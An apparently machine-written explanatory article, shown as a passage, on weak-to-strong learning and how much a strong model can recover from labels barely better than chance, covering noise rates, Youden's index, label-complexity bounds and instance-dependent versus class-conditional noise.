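# Weak-to-strong learning from supervisors barely better than chance

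## What it means for a supervisor to be barely better than chance

Weak-to-strong learning means training a capable machine-learning model on labels from a less capable source. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" for an e-mail or "false" for a statement. The source, called the weak supervisor, can be a person, a smaller model or a hand-written rule, and some of its labels are wrong. The capable model, called the strong student, gets no other labels. When the student still becomes more accurate than its supervisor, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

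The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a team at the AI company OpenAI. Developers steer language models partly by having people rate their answers, which works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. The team worried about more advanced models, which might write a million lines of code too complicated for raters to follow and judge well. To study this problem with 2023 models, the team used a small model in place of the human rater.

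A supervisor is barely better than chance when its labels are only slightly more accurate than guesses. On yes-or-no questions with as many yeses as noes, a coin flip is right 50 times in 100 on average. If a supervisor is right 51 times in 100, its labels contain some information, but very little per label.

### The three-step experiment

Burns and colleagues begin with a task whose correct answers they know. They create a weak supervisor by finetuning a small pretrained model on correct labels, which means continuing its training on the new task. The supervisor then labels examples it has not seen, and its predictions, including the mistakes, become the weak labels. Next, they finetune a much larger model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. Finally, they separately finetune the same large model on correct labels. The resulting accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how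 well the student could do with perfect supervision. They use the ceiling only for measurement, because nobody would have the correct labels in the situation the experiment imitates.

Three accuracies come out of this, and the team combines them into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 51 percent, the student 61 and the ceiling 91, the student has gained 10 of a possible 40 points, so the PGR is 0.25. A student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, one that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that falls below its supervisor has a negative PGR. PGR does not account for how well the student could do the task before finetuning. If the student in this example had scored 80 percent when prompted, with no training on the task, then finetuning on the weak labels would have lowered its score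 by 19 points, and the PGR would still be 0.25.

Burns and colleagues argue that a student can beat its supervisor because a large pretrained model may already represent the task well. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user wanted. The labels then only need to identify the task rather than teach it. However, the training objective rewards agreement with the supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong. In the peer-reviewed version of the work, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) write that with infinite data, a student naively fitted to the weak labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of zero. In their experiments, where data was finite, students usually beat their supervisors but stayed well short of the ceiling.

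### Noise rate, edge and signal factor

The noise rate η is the probability that a label is wrong. For a two-class task with balanced classes, the edge γ is the accuracy minus one half, so γ = 1/2 − η. The signal factor is twice the edge, or 1 − 2η. A supervisor with 51 percent accuracy has a noise rate of 0.49, an edge of 0.01 and a signal factor of 0.02.

The signal factor earns its name when errors are random flips that strike every input with the same probability, a pattern known as symmetric noise. Let p be the true probability that an input belongs to class 1. The noisy label is 1 if the true label is 1 and survives, or if the true label is 0 and flips. The probability of a noisy 1 is therefore

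(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives (1 − 2η)(p − 1/2). The factor 1 − 2η changes the size of the distance from one half but, as *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) notes, not its sign, as long as η is below one half. With η = 0.49, an input that certainly belongs to class 1 gets the label 1 with probability 0.51, and one that belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9 gets that label with probability 0.508.

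When a supervisor's labels are 51 percent accurate, a perfect classifier agrees with 51 percent of them, and a classifier that guesses agrees with 50 percent. The two differ by 50 points in real accuracy but by only one point in agreement with the weak labels. Differences between other classifiers shrink in the same proportion.

### Why accuracy is not enough

All this assumes balanced classes. When one class is rare, a supervisor can score well without looking at the input. The standard historical example is J. P. Finley's experimental tornado forecasts for the United States, published in 1884. According to *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), Finley reported that more than 95 percent of his tornado/no-tornado forecasts were correct. But most of the correct forecasts were of no tornado, and anyone who always predicted no tornado would have got those right too.

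Youden's index, J, removes this inflation. It is the true-positive rate (the share of real positives that the supervisor labels positive) minus the false-positive rate (the share of real negatives that it labels positive). A supervisor that always gives the same answer or tosses a coin has equal rates, so its J is zero. A perfect supervisor has a J of 1. A negative J means that reversing every label would help. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* reports a J of 0.52 for Finley's forecasts, using a meteorological name for the index. He had real skill, though much less than 95 percent accuracy suggests.

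*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two automatic judges of language-model answers. The judges had to spot safety violations in a set of 1,000 examples, of which 8.3 percent were violations. The last row of the table adds a "judge" that never reports a violation.

| Judge | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
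| Judge B | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Always "no violation" | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the three judges by accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by J and puts the useless judge first. Collot and colleagues also show that if a share x of a model's answers are violations, the judge will report a share of FPR + J·x, where FPR is its false-positive rate. The reported difference between two models' violation rates is therefore the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.02, a true difference of 50 percentage points appears as one point.

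That is the same shrinkage as before, and on balanced classes the two factors coincide. Accuracy is the average of the supervisor's success on positives and its success on negatives, each weighted by how common the class is. With equal weights,

accuracy = ½·TPR + ½·(1 − FPR) = (1 + J)/2,

where TPR is the true-positive rate. Solving for J gives J = 2 × accuracy − 1 = 1 − 2η, the signal factor. On balanced classes "barely better than chance" can therefore mean an accuracy just above one half or a J just above zero, with no difference between them. On unbalanced classes only J keeps its meaning. Burns and colleagues balanced the classes in their language tasks, so random guessing scores 50 percent on all of them.

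### Chance with more than two classes

With k equally common classes, a blind guess is right once in k times, and a supervisor's labels can still be useful when their accuracy is far below one half. The correct class only needs to be the most frequent label for an input, even if it falls short of a majority.

When symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the k − 1 wrong classes, the correct class appears with probability 1 − η and each wrong class with probability η/(k − 1). The correct class is therefore the most likely label whenever η is below (k − 1)/k, or equivalently, whenever accuracy is above 1/k. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues call this threshold the tipping point in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022). It is 90 percent wrong labels for ten classes and 99.9 percent for a thousand. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep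 Neural Networks* (2017) proves the same threshold for loss functions of a symmetric form, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves it for a method that estimates class probabilities.

The correct class leads here largely because the errors are spread evenly. A ten-class supervisor with 11 percent accuracy gives each wrong class about 9.9 percent of the labels, so the correct one leads by 1.1 points. If all the errors for a class go to a single wrong class, that class gets 89 percent of the labels and the correct one gets only 11 percent. In the analysis of Oyen and colleagues, when the errors fall evenly on s wrong classes, the tipping point is an error rate of s/(s + 1). With s = 1, that is one half, however many classes the task has.

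*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) formalizes the requirement by defining noise as class-preserving if, at every input, the most probable noisy label is also the most probable clean one. Average accuracy can't show whether this condition holds at every input, because a supervisor could label every other animal perfectly and still break the condition by calling wolves "dogs" more often than "wolves".

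### Four senses of recovering the truth

The claim that a student "can recover the truth" from weak labels may mean any of four things.

Suppose first that the student has unlimited weakly labeled data. The truth is identifiable if the distribution of inputs and weak labels determines it. Symmetric flips with a known noise rate below one half meet this condition, by the calculation above, but other errors can violate it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two worlds in which every input consists of three coin tosses u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1, and the student can use only u and z. The correct answer is u/2 + v in one world and −(u/2 + v) in the other. Each of two supervisors gives the same outputs in both worlds, so the worlds can't be distinguished from any number of weak labels. Yet a student of the first supervisor ends up with a mean squared error 1 higher than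 its teacher's in one world and 3 lower in the other. Only correct labels or an outside assumption about the supervisors' errors can determine which world the student is in.

Even when the truth is identifiable, learning it may take more labels than anyone can collect. Suppose a group of n examples all belong to the same one of two classes, and each label is wrong with probability 0.49. *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* (2023) gives a lower bound on the chance that the correct class is at least as frequent as the wrong one among the n labels, which in this case is 1 − e^(−0.0002n). The bound reaches 95 percent at about 15,000 labels but is only 18 percent at 1,000. Fewer labels may be enough in practice, since this is a worst-case guarantee, but all of them go towards deciding the class of just one group.

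Even when there are enough labels to identify the right rule, finding it may take too much computation. For example, if the rule depends on an unknown subset of 100 yes-or-no features, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible subsets, too many for any computer to check against the labels one by one. Researchers know faster methods for only some problems.

A real network adjusts its weights step by step to fit the labels it has, rather than running the best available algorithm, so it may learn the truth, the supervisor's mistakes or nothing useful. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) prove for a simplified model that when the teacher's labels approach random guessing, the student can either generalize successfully or end up guessing too, depending on the regime.

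Some of these senses can hold when earlier ones do not. For example, a pretrained network may use its own knowledge to give correct answers that the labels alone would not determine, in which case the labels explain less of the success. The cases below range from random flips in learning theory to people judging work they cannot follow. The same four questions apply to each: whether the labels determine the truth at all, how many are needed, whether an algorithm can compute the answer in feasible time, and whether a network finds it in practice.

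### Two supervisors at 51 percent

Two hypothetical supervisors label inputs for a yes-or-no task with balanced classes. The first tosses a biased coin for each input and gives the correct label with probability 0.51, whatever the input is. The second follows a fixed rule that is right on 51 percent of inputs, errs equally often on both classes, and always gives the same answer to the same input. Given 10,000 inputs, each supervisor returns about 5,100 correct labels. Both have a noise rate of 0.49, an edge of 0.01 and a J of 0.02.

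An experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that these figures leave something out. They made several sets of labels with identical error rates but different errors, for example by flipping the labels of random examples in one set and of the longest prompts in another. The PGR of the resulting students varied widely. The central question is whether a strong student can recover the truth from both of the 51 percent supervisors, only one, or neither.

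## Labels flipped at random: how many are needed as the error rate nears one half

The first of the two 51 percent supervisors mislabels each input independently with probability 49 percent. Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced the standard mathematical model of this kind of supervisor, the classification noise model, in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They proved that a student can recover the truth from such labels at any error rate below one half, and they bounded the number of labels needed.

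Their running example is a customs official learning to recognize smugglers. Travellers arrive at random from a fixed population. One rule on a list of N candidates, the target, uses visible attributes to separate smugglers perfectly from everyone else, but the official doesn't know which rule it is. During training the official searches every traveller and records the result. Each record is wrong with probability η, independently of the traveller and of all other records. The noise affects only the labels, so the travellers are still a fair sample of the population.

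The official only needs a rule that approximates the target. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable probability of getting a rule whose error exceeds ε. An official who wants to be 98 percent sure of finding a rule that classifies at least 80 percent of travellers correctly would set ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02. Learning theorists call this "probably approximately correct" learning, or PAC learning.

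With perfect records, the official can keep any rule that agrees with all of them. A rule with an error above ε agrees with all m records with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). About (1/ε) ln(N/δ) records are therefore enough to eliminate every such rule with probability 1 − δ. But a single wrong record can eliminate the target rule too, so Angluin and Laird choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest records.

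### Why the best rule still comes out ahead

A rule can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label is correct, or the rule is right and the label has flipped. If the rule's true error is e, these cases have probabilities e(1 − η) and (1 − e)η. Adding them gives

noisy error = η + (1 − 2η) × true error.

The expected noisy error rises linearly with the true error whenever η is below one half, so both errors rank the rules in the same order. With η = 0.49, a rule with 10 percent true error disagrees with 49.2 percent of the labels, only 0.2 points more than the target. Unlimited labels would make even the smallest gap detectable, so the target is identifiable.

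At η = 0.5 the line is flat and the labels contain no information about the target. Above one half it slopes downwards, and the worst rule fits the labels best. A student therefore has to know which side of one half the noise rate is on. Labels from the target with a noise rate of 0.49 have exactly the same distribution as labels from the opposite rule with a noise rate of 0.51, so a student cannot distinguish the two cases however much data it has.

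For c classes with errors spread evenly among the wrong classes, *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* derives a similar linear relation, with slope 1 − ηc/(c − 1) instead of 1 − 2η. With ten classes and labels that are wrong 80 percent of the time, every difference in error measured on those labels is one ninth of its true size.

### Counting the labels

The student can measure disagreement rates only on its own sample, where they fluctuate around their expected values. By the identity, a bad rule, meaning one with a true error above ε, has an expected disagreement rate more than s = ε(1 − 2η) above the target's rate of η. If the target's observed rate falls below the halfway point, η + s/2, and every bad rule's observed rate falls above it, the student will choose a rule with a true error of at most ε.

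Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a rate ends up on the wrong side. With m independent labels, the probability that an observed frequency exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²), and the same limit applies to falling short by t. Here t = s/2, so the limit is e^(−ms²/2). Angluin and Laird require this to be at most δ/(2N) for each rule, which keeps the total probability of failure below δ. Solving for m gives

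m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

Suppose there are a million candidate rules, the tolerance is 0.05 and δ is 0.01. The numerator is 2 ln(200,000,000), or about 38.2. At η = 0.49 the denominator is 0.0025 × 0.0004, or one millionth, so about 38 million labels are enough. The number of rules matters much less than the noise, because the bound grows only with its logarithm. With a billion rules instead of a million, the bound rises to 52 million.

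The power of ε in this bound is too pessimistic. The bound applies Hoeffding's inequality to each disagreement rate separately, although the two rates share most of their fluctuation. When the target and a rival rule give the same answer on an input, a flipped label counts against both, so only inputs on which they differ can put the rival ahead.

A rival with error ε disagrees with the target on a share ε of inputs. On each of these, the label matches the target's answer with probability 1 − η and the rival's with probability η. After m labels, the target is expected to have matched mε(1 − 2η) more labels than the rival, and the standard deviation of this lead is at most √(mε). The expected lead is large compared with the standard deviation once m is well above 1/(ε(1 − 2η)²), which has ε where the earlier bound had ε².

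The Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for sums of independent variables, turns this into a guarantee. It limits the probability that the rival draws level or gets ahead to (1 − ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))^m, which is at most e^(−mε(1−2η)²/2). Rivals with larger errors are even less likely to catch up. Adding the probabilities for all N rules and solving for m gives

m ≥ 2 ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²).

Angluin and Laird mention that Laird's 1987 dissertation already contained a bound of this order. The table compares the two formulas for a million rules, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

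| Label accuracy | η | Labels by Hoeffding | Labels by the variance argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 380,000 | 18,000 |
| 51% | 0.49 | 38 million | 1.8 million |
| 50.1% | 0.499 | 3.8 billion | 180 million |

Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, such as all the straight lines that could divide a plane. For these, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d replaces ln N. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but can't split any four points in all sixteen. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels succeeds with about d/(εγ²) labels, up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the supervisor's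 edge.

### Why a tenfold smaller edge costs a hundredfold more labels

Both columns of the table grow by a factor of 100 from one row to the next, while the edge shrinks by a factor of 10, because random fluctuations average out slowly. In 10,000 labels with 51 percent accuracy, the expected number of correct labels is 5,100, which is 100 more than half. The standard deviation is about 50, so this excess is two standard deviations. At 50.1 percent accuracy, the excess is only 10 labels, and the standard deviation is still about 50. Collecting 100 times as many labels multiplies the excess by 100 but the standard deviation by only 10, which brings the excess back to two standard deviations.

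The same noise affects gradient descent, where each label pushes the model's weights by some amount. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the average squared size of that push under random flips, for a simplified version of training a system that scores the steps of another model's reasoning. The labels keep moving the weights even when the model already has the right answer. For an input that the model correctly assigns a 99 percent chance of belonging to class 1, the paper's formula implies that raising η from 0 to 0.49 makes the average squared push about 49 times larger.

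### How much information one label carries

A better algorithm can't remove the square, because the information in each label shrinks at the same rate. A correct yes-or-no label with balanced classes carries one bit. If it flips with probability η, it carries 1 − H(η) bits about the true answer, where H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η) measures the uncertainty that the flip adds. Near η = ½ this is approximately

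(2/ln 2)γ² ≈ 2.9γ² bits.

The expansion has no linear term in γ because H is flat at its maximum, one half. At 51 percent accuracy, a label carries about 0.00029 bits, so one bit takes roughly 3,500 labels. Picking out one of a million equally likely rules takes about 20 bits, or about 69,000 labels, even if every label is as informative as possible.

Most labels carry less information than that in practice, because they fall on inputs where the remaining candidates agree. Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, use this to derive a lower bound for clean labels, and the argument carries over to noisy ones. They consider one common input, whose answer is known, and d rare inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The rare inputs share a total probability of 4ε. A student whose error is at most ε must get at least three quarters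 of them right, which requires a number of bits proportional to d. But a random example is a rare input only with probability 4ε, and the noisy label of a rare input carries at most about 2.9γ² bits. The student therefore needs at least on the order of d/(εγ²) labels, or equivalently d/(ε(1 − 2η)²).

Simon proved a lower bound of this order in 1996. Arunachalam and de Wolf extended it to students that receive each example as a quantum state, showing that they need just as many examples. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, compare the information a student must acquire with the information a noisy sample contains. For some natural classes, including half-spaces and axis-parallel rectangles, they raise Simon's bound by a factor of log(1/ε) when the noise rate is not close to zero. They also generalize an earlier result by Aslam and Decatur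 for a task with just two rules that differ on a single input of probability ε. All these bounds apply even to students with unlimited computing power. They describe the hardest tasks in a class, so a particular task may need fewer labels, but no method can guarantee success on every task unless the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and one half.

### Effective clean labels

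The square suggests a simple exchange rate. If n labels flip independently with probability η, they are worth about

n(1 − 2η)²

correct ones. This is the number of effective clean labels. For example, 10,000 labels with 52 percent accuracy have a signal factor of 0.04, so they are worth about 16 clean labels. The coin-tossing supervisor, with its 10,000 labels at 51 percent, has provided the equivalent of four. At 75 percent accuracy, the same number of labels would be worth 2,500.

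The count reliably shows how the number of labels needed grows, but its constant factor depends on the calculation. At 51 percent accuracy, the count gives 2,500 noisy labels for each clean one, while a calculation based on information content gives about 3,500. At the same accuracy, the two guarantees for choosing among N rules, (1/ε) ln(N/δ) for clean labels and 2 ln(N/δ)/(ε(1 − 2η)²) for noisy ones, differ by a factor of 5,000.

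The number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label may also grow as the student's target error rate, ε, shrinks. For the classes that Gentile and Helmbold study, the number of noisy labels required includes a factor of log(1/ε) that is absent from their lower bound for clean labels.

The formula also leaves out what a student can learn from the inputs alone, such as what a typical input looks like. Ten thousand noisy labels come with 10,000 undamaged inputs, while 16 clean labels come with only 16, so the noisy set is more useful than the formula indicates for any method that also learns from unlabeled data. If the errors are not independent, the formula may not apply at all, because a supervisor that repeats the same mistake on every similar input does not become more informative as n grows.

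With more than two classes, a label's information content is a better guide to its worth than the square of the shrinkage factor. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by replacing 80 percent of the labels with random wrong digits. A clean label for one of ten digits carries about 3.32 bits, and one of these noisy labels carries about 0.064, so 60,000 noisy labels should be worth about 1,150 clean ones. In the experiment, they were worth about 1,000. Squaring the ten-class shrinkage factor of one ninth gives only 740.

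### When the student does not know the noise rate

The student needs to know η only to decide when it has enough labels, not to choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. Angluin and Laird show that the student can estimate a safe upper bound on η from the labels themselves, as long as η is below one half.

By the identity, the target's expected disagreement rate is exactly the noise rate η, and no other rule's is lower. The student can therefore use the lowest disagreement rate among all the rules to estimate η. But it doesn't know in advance how precise the estimate has to be, because it takes far more data to distinguish 0.49 from one half than to distinguish 0.3 from one half.

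Angluin and Laird find an upper bound on the error rate η through a series of guesses. The student first tests whether η is below 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16. Each new guess halves the distance to one half and uses a larger sample. The student stops when the lowest observed disagreement rate is clearly below the current guess. For η = 0.49, it stops with high probability by the seventh round, where the guess is about 0.496.

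Using 0.496 instead of 0.49 raises the Hoeffding bound in the example from 38 million labels to about 250 million. If the procedure stops on schedule, the increase is at most 16-fold, however close η is to one half. Not knowing the noise rate therefore changes the constant, but the number of labels needed still grows as the inverse square of the gap between η and one half.

### Finding the rule in reasonable time

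So far the student has compared every rule with every label, which takes too long when there are many rules. Angluin and Laird show that shortcuts are hard to find even for simple rules, such as "an e-mail is spam if it has all of these features". With 100 possible features, there are 2^100 such rules. Finding the one that disagrees with the fewest labels in an arbitrary set of examples is NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

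But the student only needs a good rule, and it can often find one without solving the general problem. Angluin and Laird test the features one at a time, so 100 features take 100 tests instead of a search through 2^100 rules. Each test measures the share of e-mails labeled spam among those that lack the feature. If the true rule requires the feature, none of these e-mails is really spam, so the expected share is exactly η. If the share is clearly higher, some of them really are spam, and the student can drop the feature from its rule.

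Kearns (1998) generalized this idea in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*. He considered algorithms that use statistics, such as the share of e-mails that contain the word *winner* and are spam, instead of individual examples. Each statistic has to be accurate only to within a stated margin. Kearns proved that any efficient algorithm of this kind can also learn efficiently from randomly flipped labels at any noise rate below one half.

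The proof shows how to recover each clean statistic from noisy data. Suppose 10 percent of e-mails contain "winner" and 8 percent both contain it and are spam. The first figure does not depend on the labels, so noise leaves it alone. With η = 0.49, the share that contain the word and have the label "spam" is

0.02 × 0.08 + 0.49 × 0.10 = 0.0506.

The student can reverse this calculation by subtracting 0.49 × 0.10 from 0.0506 and dividing the result by 0.02, which gives 0.08 again. But the division also multiplies every sampling error by 50. To make the corrected statistic as accurate as one from clean labels, the student has to measure the noisy share 50 times more precisely, which takes about 2,500 times as many labels, the same factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² as before.

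The correction requires a good value for η. If the student used 0.495 in this example, it would get 0.11 instead of 0.08. Kearns runs the whole algorithm once for each value on a fine grid of possible noise rates, reusing the same measurements. The student then keeps the rule that agrees best with the noisy labels, which works because those labels preserve the ranking of the rules.

The theorem covers a wide range of problems, because Kearns found that practically every efficient PAC algorithm then known could be recast in terms of statistics. The notable exception is the class of parity functions, which depend on whether a count of features is odd or even. One of his examples is learning a flat boundary through the origin when inputs are spread evenly in all directions. The error of any trial boundary is then proportional to its angle from the true one, so a student can locate the true boundary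 by measuring the errors of a few trial boundaries.

In Kearns's result, "any noise rate below one half" means any fixed rate, and the running time may grow as that rate approaches one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the result as one for rates bounded away from one half. Kearns's result assumes that all inputs have the same rate. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) extends the approach to a broad class of noise models in which the probability of a flip varies from input to input.

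Efficient here means that the resources needed grow as a polynomial, which can still be steep. For rules that use only k of many possible features, Kearns's method needs a number of labels that grows with k³ and 1/ε⁴. Fast algorithms may be unable to avoid some of these extra labels. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2023) studies flat boundaries in d dimensions when the inputs follow a normal distribution. About d/ε labels contain enough information to find the boundary, but when one class is rare, any efficient algorithm based on statistics may need a number of labels that grows with 1/ε². Wang and Zarifis find evidence of the same gap when every input lies at least a certain distance from the boundary. In these cases, only a student with time for a far more exhaustive search seems able to reduce the growth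 in labels from 1/ε² to 1/ε, as the variance argument suggests.

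## Two supervisors with 51 percent accuracy: random errors and errors that depend on the input

With enough labels, the coin-tossing supervisor's mistakes average out, but the second supervisor follows a fixed rule and repeats its mistakes however many labels it gives.

Most real supervisors fall somewhere between the two. They tend to mislabel difficult or ambiguous inputs, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes. This tendency can be strong. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) corrupted a dataset's labels ten times with uniform random noise and ten times with noise from a language model. The uniform errors did not concentrate on particular examples, while the language model's errors repeatedly fell on the same ones. Noise whose rate, η(x), varies with the input x is called instance-dependent.

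### What a student with unlimited labels learns

Suppose every question has one correct answer, and the student can learn a separate answer for each input. With unlimited labels, it sees how often the supervisor gives each answer to each input. To disagree with as few labels as possible, it picks the more common answer, which is correct wherever η(x) is below one half. Therefore

student accuracy = P(η(x) < 1/2).

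The supervisor's own accuracy is the average of 1 − η(x), which is a different quantity. The four supervisors below are all right 51 percent of the time, but their students have very different accuracies.

| Supervisor | Where it is right | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 51% of the time on every input | 100% |
| Small weak spot | 52% of the time on 90% of inputs, 42% on the rest | 90% |
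| Narrow expert | 90% of the time on 40% of inputs, 25% on the rest | 40% |
| Fixed rule | Always on 51% of inputs, never on the rest | 51% |

The narrow expert's student ends up 11 points less accurate than its supervisor. On inputs in the expert's area, accuracy rises from the supervisor's 90 percent to 100 percent, which adds 4 points overall. On the other inputs it falls from 25 percent to zero, which subtracts 15. More labels per input make this student less accurate. It would be right 51 percent of the time if it copied a single label for each input and 48 percent if it took the majority of three independent labels. With more labels, its accuracy would approach 40 percent.

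The student's accuracy can be much lower than that. Suppose η(x) is above one half on a share q of inputs. The supervisor's accuracy is at most 100 percent on those inputs and at most 50 percent on the rest, so its overall accuracy is at most q + (1 − q)/2. For this bound to reach 51 percent, q must be at least 0.02, so a supervisor with 51 percent accuracy guarantees the student an accuracy of only 2 percent. For example, a supervisor that is perfect on 3 percent of inputs and right 49.5 percent of the time on the rest would lead its student to an accuracy of 3 percent.

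In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) turn this input-by-input view into a general theory. Its central quantity, relative signal strength, compares how clearly the noisy labels favour the right answer with how clearly the true labels do. For two classes, it is the distance of a class's probability from one half under the noisy labels, divided by the same distance under the true labels. It is zero if the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half. When every input has one correct answer, relative signal strength equals the signal factor at that input, 1 − 2η(x), with negative values replaced by zero. The uniform supervisor has a strength of 0.02 on every input. The narrow expert has a strength of 0.8 on 40 percent of inputs and zero on the rest.

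Suppose the strength is above κ on all but a share ε of inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every method that uses only the n noisy labels has an excess error of at least

(1 − 1/K)ε + a term proportional to 1/(κ√n),

where K is the number of classes and the excess is measured against the best possible classifier. More labels shrink the second term, at the same inverse-square price as for random flips, but they leave the first one alone. Ordinary training that ignores the noise comes close to this limit. Its excess error is at most ε plus a term of order √V/(κ√n), up to logarithmic factors, where V measures the complexity of the rules available to the student. This guarantee requires the student to be able to represent the best classifier for the noisy labels.

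For two classes, the unavoidable part is ε/2, while ordinary training may lose all of ε. A student that knew where the supervisor fails could avoid the extra loss by guessing there. With the narrow expert, such a student would reach 70 percent. If it also knew that the expert was usually wrong on those inputs, it could reverse the labels and reach 100 percent. But the student can't learn either fact from the noisy labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) similarly concludes that the unavoidable error is proportional to the noise level and that ordinary training does as well as any other method in that respect.

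### Errors that depend only on the class

The student can do much better if the supervisor's errors depend only on the true class, with one error rate for positives and another for negatives (class-conditional noise). For example, a supervisor might mislabel 68 percent of positives and 30 percent of negatives. On balanced classes its accuracy is (32 + 70)/2 = 51 percent, and its Youden index is 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02. Both classes get mostly negative labels, so an ordinary student with unlimited data always answers "negative" and is right half the time.

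Yet the labels still separate the classes perfectly. Positives get a positive label 32 percent of the time and negatives 30 percent of the time, so the student only has to draw the line at 31 percent instead of 50. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive this threshold for any pair of error rates. If ρ₊ is the error rate on positives and ρ₋ the rate on negatives, the student should answer "positive" when the probability of a positive label exceeds

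(1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2.

This works as long as ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1, which is the same as requiring a Youden index above zero.

Moving the threshold is easy for a model that estimates probabilities. For other models, the student can instead multiply the training penalty for contradicting a positive label by 0.69 and the penalty for contradicting a negative one by 0.31. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the weighted error on noisy labels is then a constant plus the true error multiplied by (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2, which is 0.01 in the example. Both errors therefore rank all classifiers in the same order.

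They also give a correction that works for any bounded loss, the number that training tries to minimize. Let L₊ be the loss if the true answer is positive and L₋ the loss if it is negative. In the example, the student replaces the loss for a positive label with 35L₊ − 34L₋ and the loss for a negative label with 16L₋ − 15L₊. An input that is really positive gets a positive label 32 percent of the time, so its average corrected loss is

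0.32(35L₊ − 34L₋) + 0.68(16L₋ − 15L₊) = L₊.

The average is exactly what correct labels would have given. But individual terms are up to 35 times as large as before and mostly cancel out, so the student needs many labels before the average is stable.

These corrections use the supervisor's error rates, which the student may not know, but sometimes it can do without them. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, discuss a result by Menon and colleagues about balanced error, the average of a classifier's error rates on the two classes. A classifier that minimizes balanced error on noisy labels also minimizes it on clean ones, whatever the supervisor's error rates are. In the example, 31 percent of all labels are positive, and giving the two labels equal total weight produces exactly the weights 0.69 and 0.31, up to scale. A student that knows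 the true classes are balanced can therefore correct for this supervisor's errors without knowing their rates.

Estimating the error rates themselves requires an assumption about the true label probabilities. In the example, some inputs get positive labels 32 percent of the time and others 30 percent. Two explanations predict exactly these frequencies. A very noisy supervisor could be labeling clear positives and clear negatives, or every label could be correct and the inputs ambiguous, with true probabilities of 32 and 30 percent.

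Blanchard and colleagues give two conditions under which the noise rates can be determined from the labels. First, the share of positive-labeled examples that are really negative and the share of negative-labeled examples that are really positive must add up to less than 1. Second, the classes must be mutually irreducible, meaning that neither is a mixture of the other and something else. Roughly, some inputs must be almost certainly positive and others almost certainly negative. The lowest probability of a positive label for any input is then the false-positive rate, 30 percent in the example, and the highest is the true-positive rate, 32 percent.

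Blanchard and colleagues prove that only the explanation of the labels with the most noise satisfies both conditions. The "no errors" explanation always fits the data too, so we cannot confirm from the labels that the noisiest explanation is the true one. That assumption is plausible in their application, distinguishing neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector, because the fission events that produce neutrons also produce gamma rays, so they could not collect pure samples. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) states that the model is also unidentifiable without structural assumptions when there are more than two classes.

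### When the labels determine the truth

If the error rate η(x) can vary freely from input to input, the labels for each input are again ambiguous. Suppose 75 percent of the labels for a question are "yes". This could happen because the answer is yes and η(x) is 0.25, or because the answer is no and η(x) is 0.75.

The narrow expert shows how misleading this can be. Its labels are split 90 to 10 on some inputs and 75 to 25 on the others. A student that assumes the majority is always right will conclude that its supervisor has an accuracy of

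0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 81 percent.

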